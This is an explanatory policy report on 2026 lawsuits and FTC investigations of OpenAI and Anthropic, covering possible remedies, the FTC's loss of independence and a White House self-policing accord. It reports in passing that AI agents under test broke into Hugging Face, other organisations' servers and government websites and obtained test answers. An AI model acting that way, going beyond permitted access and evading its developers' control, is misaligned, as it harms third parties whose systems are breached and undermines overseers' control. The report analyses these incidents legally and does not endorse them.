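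Florida's request is part of the lawsuit it filed in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the original suit has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In September the state asked the judge for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state cited agents that had hacked other organisations' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge.

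Florida's request for a temporary order against OpenAI is very broad. The order would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) summarises the attorney general's reason as OpenAI's inability to regulate its own technology. A judge would normally want a close connection between the alleged violation and the temporary order, and a suit about harm to ChatGPT's users is an awkward basis for halting research on unreleased models. It is not clear whether the court has ruled on the request.

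California's case is the closest so far to one the FTC might bring. The state's unfair competition law, which is similar to Section 5, bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The complaint accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests carelessly and of misleading people about its precautions, which are the two theories the FTC could use. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab had found (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

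Pusateri's reply is a weak legal defence, even if it is true. If every lab's agents misbehave, each lab has more reason to expect misbehaviour from its own. The reply would help OpenAI only if the other labs' experience showed that no reasonable precaution would have worked.

California also has tools that the FTC lacks. It can allege a public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a community shares, without showing that any particular consumer lost money. It can also seek $2,500 from each defendant for a first violation, whereas the FTC usually cannot fine a first-time violator. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian.

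Other states may follow. In August, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI over its safeguards and oversight (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He had earlier joined 14 other Republican attorneys general in telling the company to preserve documents (MLex, 2026). Vivian Dong of LASST told MLex that state laws against unfair and deceptive practices were a promising way to respond to the breach, and that a state might build a false-advertising case. LASST sued OpenAI the next month, so she was not a neutral observer, but California then made much the same argument.

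Legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say private victims would more likely sue for negligence. They would have to show that a lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which each new incident makes easier to show. A ruling on foreseeability in any of these cases would give the FTC and the labs a good idea of how judges see the question, though it would not bind the FTC or a federal court.

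### What an order could require

If the FTC won or settled a case about AI agents, the most useful result would probably be a set of rules for testing them. The LabMD decision suggests the rules should be specific. An order could forbid a lab from running hacking tests on any machine with a route to the public internet, or require that a named employee be able to stop every test at once. A judge could tell whether the lab had obeyed either rule. An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards for AI agents" would be much harder to enforce, even if the lab had agreed to it in a settlement.

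Wyndham's settlement shows one way to make a broad duty measurable. The company agreed to keep a security programme for 20 years and to have its protection of card data audited each year against the payment card industry's own standard. No comparable standard has been established for containing AI agents. The FTC would have to write one into the order or let an outside assessor judge what is adequate, and a standard written in 2026 could be obsolete within a year. Labs are also likely to know more than the agency about which precautions work.

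The FTC could follow the Rite Aid order and ban a risky activity temporarily. It might bar a lab from running tests with reduced safeguards until an independent assessor had approved the test environment. A total ban on such tests would be a mistake, because the lab would know less about what its models can do.

The harshest remedy is an order to delete a model. The FTC's first prominent use of it was against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos. The agency said Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 consent order required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million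 and agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

Both companies had allegedly built their models with data they had no right to use that way. The reasoning was that a company should not keep the benefit of a violation after deleting the data. OpenAI had already trained its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so deleting them would not take away anything the company gained from the breach. The reasoning would fit better if OpenAI had used the stolen test answers, or records of the attack, to train a later model, but there is no public evidence that it did.

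The FTC might have a stronger case for making a lab delete a model if it found that the lab had broken its promises about customers' data, such as by training on chats after users had opted out. But a frontier model can cost billions of dollars to replace, and millions of people may depend on it. Everalbum and WW International accepted deletion in settlements, so if a lab refused, a court would probably have to decide whether Section 5 allows such a drastic remedy. The current commissioners, who set aside the much milder Rytr order because it burdened innovation, seem unlikely to bring such a case.

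## What FTC leaders and the White House say they are trying to do

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, and her successor Andrew Ferguson have both said that AI companies must obey the same consumer protection law as other businesses. They disagree about how early the agency should act and how broadly it can apply that law. The White House has given the FTC two main written instructions on AI, one about old cases and the other about state laws. Neither called for an investigation of AI agents.

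### Khan's case for acting early

Khan explained her reasoning in a May 2023 New York Times essay that compared AI with the online services that emerged in the mid-2000s. Those services were innovative and often free, but they came to depend on collecting personal data, and a few companies became dominant before the government responded. Khan wanted the FTC to enforce existing law while the AI market was still young. She wrote that the agency would pursue companies supplying AI tools to scammers as well as the scammers.

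The FTC sent its demand to OpenAI two months later, then began the partnerships study and Operation AI Comply. The Rytr case came closest to the idea in Khan's essay, because Rytr supplied a tool that other people might misuse.

Early enforcement has an advantage because a company can change a product more cheaply before millions of people depend on it. But the FTC may have little evidence of harm when a market is new, as in the Rytr case. Acting early also doesn't guarantee a result. The 2023 investigation of OpenAI, for example, still has no public outcome.

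### Ferguson's narrower aim

Ferguson wants the FTC to punish AI companies that lie about their products, but not to act as a general regulator of AI. He made that distinction in his dissent in the Rytr case, and as chairman he has mostly followed it. The agency has continued to sue over false claims about AI, has planned no AI rules, and has studied companion chatbots rather than suing their makers.

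The 2026 investigation is harder to fit into this approach. Ferguson could treat a case limited to a false safety promise like any other case of dishonest advertising, but with an order on how a lab must test its agents, the FTC would be setting safety requirements for AI development, even if only for one company at a time. Ferguson has said that people must answer for what their AI tools do, which suggests he might accept such an order after an actual break-in. He has not publicly explained how he would distinguish enforcement from regulation.

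He has also accused AI firms of stirring up fear to win rules that would keep out smaller rivals. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree with one another to limit AI development.

The concern about smaller rivals makes some economic sense. If a new law required safety tests that cost $10 million a year, a lab with billions of dollars in revenue could easily pay for them, but a company with twenty employees might have to close.

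However, labs would make these two requests whether they sincerely feared their own technology or wanted to restrict competition. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, and one that agrees with its competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, so a lab that feared its technology would want either a rule that binds everyone or permission to coordinate.

### What the AI Action Plan produced

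The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its Biden-era investigations and its existing orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The clearest public result came that December, when the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, though it may also have closed investigations without announcing it.

The plan does not prevent the FTC from opening new investigations, so the 2026 demands do not contradict it. But the commissioners would have trouble ignoring its reasoning if they wanted a strict consent order with a frontier lab. An order requiring outside approval before certain tests could delay a model for months, a much greater burden than Rytr's loss of one writing function. The FTC would presumably have to argue that more serious harm justified this burden.

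### The executive order and the proposed policy statement

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which asked the FTC to help challenge state AI laws. It gave the agency 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published its explanation on 1 July 2026, at least three months late and only as a proposal. The agency announced that the commissioners had approved the proposal 2–0 and would take public comments until 31 July. They do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

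The order used Colorado's AI law, which the state has since revised, as an example, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Suppose a state requires the developer of a hiring tool to adjust its rankings so that they do not discriminate unlawfully. The FTC's argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Employers expect the tool to give its most accurate ranking.
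2. The state's law makes the developer change that ranking for another purpose.
3. If the developer does not tell employers, it deceives them and violates Section 5.
4. The state's law therefore conflicts with federal law, and federal law prevails.

The third step is the weakest. The FTC accepts in its proposal that a clear enough disclosure can prevent deception, so a developer could often obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. The FTC also acknowledges that the FTC Act has no express provision overriding state laws, as Branch notes.

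The first two steps are also open to challenge. State attorneys general (2026) argued in their comment on the proposal that AI models are not inherently unbiased, so removing unlawful bias does not necessarily make their answers less accurate. For example, a hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions might repeat its managers' prejudices.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, suggested that the FTC may have meant only that a company cannot defend itself against a Section 5 charge by showing that it obeyed a state law. That would be a reasonable position, but it would not override any state laws. The group thought the existing legal grounds for finding that a federal law implicitly overrides state law fit the FTC Act poorly.

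The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and could use vague standards to improperly pressure developers. Ferguson had objected to the Rytr and Snap cases on free-speech grounds, but his proposal would involve the FTC much more directly in what chatbots tell people.

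Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the proposal differs from the FTC's earlier work on exaggerated claims about what AI can do. The proposal concerns companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed aims, including political ones. A company could violate it by secretly instructing a chatbot to favour one party. The Hugging Face breach has little in common with this, because OpenAI's agents pursued their task in a way that nobody at the company is known to have wanted.

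The proposal is good evidence that the FTC acts on the president's AI policy when he asks it to. Branch writes that the proposal closely matches the administration's wider agenda, including an order against "woke AI" in government. But it is little help in working out what the FTC wants from the 2026 investigation, which has a different subject and, as far as outsiders know, did not begin with a written presidential order.

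### The accord of 29 September

The White House responded to public fears about AI by relying on the companies to control themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder Elon Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord contains four steps, including "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check those controls, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports.

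The accord also left open turning these steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". It carries no penalties or timetable, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more cautious, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

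Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it tried to balance innovation with regulation. Robin Jia, also at the university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and cited the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

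The critics are right that the accord is weak by itself. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, and there is no penalty for breaking its voluntary promises. But the FTC could make parts of it more useful. Although the agency would struggle to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", it could easily check whether a company that advertised its participation had hired an auditor or set up a board committee. Without a deadline, the company could still say it intended to do so later.

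The audits could also produce evidence for the FTC. If an auditor warned a lab's board in a report that the lab's test environments were insecure, the FTC could demand the report and compare it with what the lab told customers. The accord does not require the companies to send such reports to the FTC.

The FTC confirmed its investigation the next day. This could seem to contradict the White House, which had just praised the companies for policing themselves, or it could be a way to pressure them to keep their promises. The agency had opened the investigation weeks or months earlier, so the accord cannot have prompted it, but the close timing may have been deliberate. No public evidence settles this.

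### Ferguson and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its four named members are Ferguson; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

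News outlets disagree about Ferguson's rank:

- Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) names Clayton as the leader and Ferguson as a member.
- Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, has Clayton and Ferguson heading it together.
- Stan has all four officials leading it.

It is therefore reasonable to call Ferguson a co-chair, though the title is not certain. The title probably matters less than his two roles. The task force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. As FTC chairman, Ferguson is investigating two of those AI companies and may have to decide whether to accuse them of breaking the law.

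These roles could conflict. An enforcement case that slowed OpenAI or Anthropic might protect consumers but make it harder for the task force to keep the country ahead. A lab might also think cooperating with the task force would lead the FTC to treat it more gently, even if Ferguson never suggested this.

The task force has no budget or authority from Congress, according to Stan, so it cannot issue a civil investigative demand (CID) or sue anyone. The FTC Act also restricts how the agency shares documents obtained through a CID, so Ferguson could not freely pass the labs' records to the other members. The main risk is that the president now has a regular way to discuss AI companies with the official investigating them.

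### How much independence the FTC has left

The Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* upheld Congress's limits on firing FTC commissioners, and for 90 years a president could not lawfully fire one over a policy disagreement. Trump nevertheless dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. According to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*, he wrote that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities".

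The Supreme Court sided with Trump on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The majority found that the FTC uses executive power when it issues rules, decides cases in its own tribunal or sues in federal court. The Court therefore held that the limits on firing commissioners were unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

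Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution has no general provision on removing officials and that the Court had upset more than a century of law and practice. She also questioned why the Federal Reserve should keep its protection, which the Court upheld in a separate case that day. But the ruling settles the matter for the FTC unless a later Court overrules it.

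The decision confirmed a change already under way. In February 2025, the White House listed the FTC among the "so-called independent agencies" it intended to rein in, according to Truth on the Market's *Termination Tuesday* (2025). Weil's *Same as the Old Boss* notes that the White House had significant influence over the FTC's priorities even before the ruling, but that the protection against firing may have helped give commissioners from the other party a voice.

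That voice is gone because only Ferguson and his fellow Republican Mark Meador remain. The law limits how many seats each party can hold, but as NPR points out, nothing stops a president from firing the other party's commissioners and leaving their seats empty.

The loss of dissenting commissioners also makes the 2026 investigation harder to judge from outside. When Ferguson dissented in the Rytr case, he told the public that the FTC had no example of a fake review, a weakness the majority had no reason to publicize. If the FTC now filed a similarly weak complaint against Anthropic, or dropped a strong one against OpenAI, no Democratic commissioner would be there to explain what was wrong with the decision. Meador could still disagree, and because only two commissioners vote, he could block a complaint, but Trump could fire him too.

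The membership may soon change again. In November 2026 Trump withdrew the nomination of David MacNeil, chief executive of the car accessories company WeatherTech, and chose Chris Mufarrige instead. The Senate held a hearing on 1 December, and Godoy reports that the administration is hurrying to confirm its nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mufarrige now leads the FTC's consumer protection work, so as a commissioner he might vote on a complaint his former staff had prepared, unless he recused himself.

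Congress could restore some balance without limiting the president's power to fire commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require an agency to have a minimum number of commissioners before it acts, or require more than a simple majority for some decisions. If a complaint needed four votes out of five, for instance, at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. But Trump could veto such a law, and Democrats are unlikely to have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

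The ruling did not change what the FTC has to prove. If OpenAI or Anthropic contests a case, a federal court will still decide whether its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company could also argue that the government was punishing it for its political views. But it would get those protections only after paying for lawyers and producing thousands of documents.

### Competing explanations for the investigation

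Outsiders can explain the 2026 investigation as a response to real harm, an attempt to resist the largest labs' influence over regulation, or a way to pressure companies the administration dislikes. The FTC could have all three motives at once, and different people there may have different ones.

The FTC's choice of targets fits the first explanation well. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two labs to receive document demands, had both disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The reported requests for records of security incidents and safeguards also fit. The main problem is that the officials say Ferguson opened the investigation before the Hugging Face breach. If he did, this explanation doesn't account for why the investigation began.

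Ferguson's distrust of the labs could explain the early start. Rugaber and colleagues note, for example, that Amodei has been one of the most outspoken supporters of slowing AI development. If Ferguson thought warnings like his were partly a way to win favourable rules, he might have wanted to check whether the labs' internal records supported them. This could also explain why the FTC included METR, whose assessments inform the public debate about AI risk.

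But there is little direct evidence that the FTC is investigating this. Ferguson's remarks are better evidence of his attitude to the labs than of the legal theory his staff are pursuing, and the reported demands do not mention lobbying, proposed laws or smaller competitors. The agency would also struggle to build a case on such lobbying, because the First Amendment generally protects asking the government for a law that hurts one's rivals.

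Anthropic has come close to alleging political pressure, warning in its securities filing that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. In February 2026, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. When the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives that October, Curi (2026) wrote in *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm the warning.

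The strongest evidence for this view is that the FTC named only Anthropic when it confirmed the demands for testimony, although OpenAI's known incidents were at least as serious. The FTC also confirmed the demands on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, when bad news could do the most damage.

But OpenAI and Anthropic received document demands of about the same length on the same day. The FTC's spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. The agency may have named Anthropic only because a reporter asked about it. Anthropic also had a legal reason to include the warning in its filing, whether or not it expected unfair treatment. The public evidence shows that Anthropic is under scrutiny, but not that the FTC is treating it worse than OpenAI.

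Political pressure could also be aimed at both labs because they have asked for stricter rules. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic cannot test this. A better test would be how the FTC treats companies with closer ties to the president, such as Musk's xAI. Musk sat beside Trump at the White House lunch on the day of the accord. If the FTC learned of similar break-ins by xAI's agents and did nothing, that would be strong evidence of favouritism. If it sent xAI, Google and Meta the same questions, the investigation would look much more like an ordinary inquiry into an industry-wide problem.

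For now, the best-supported explanation for what the FTC has asked, and whom it asked first, is that it is responding to real harm. Ferguson's suspicion of the labs probably contributed to his early interest. Political targeting is a less well-supported explanation, but the president's power over the commissioners makes it harder to rule out than it would have been in 2023.
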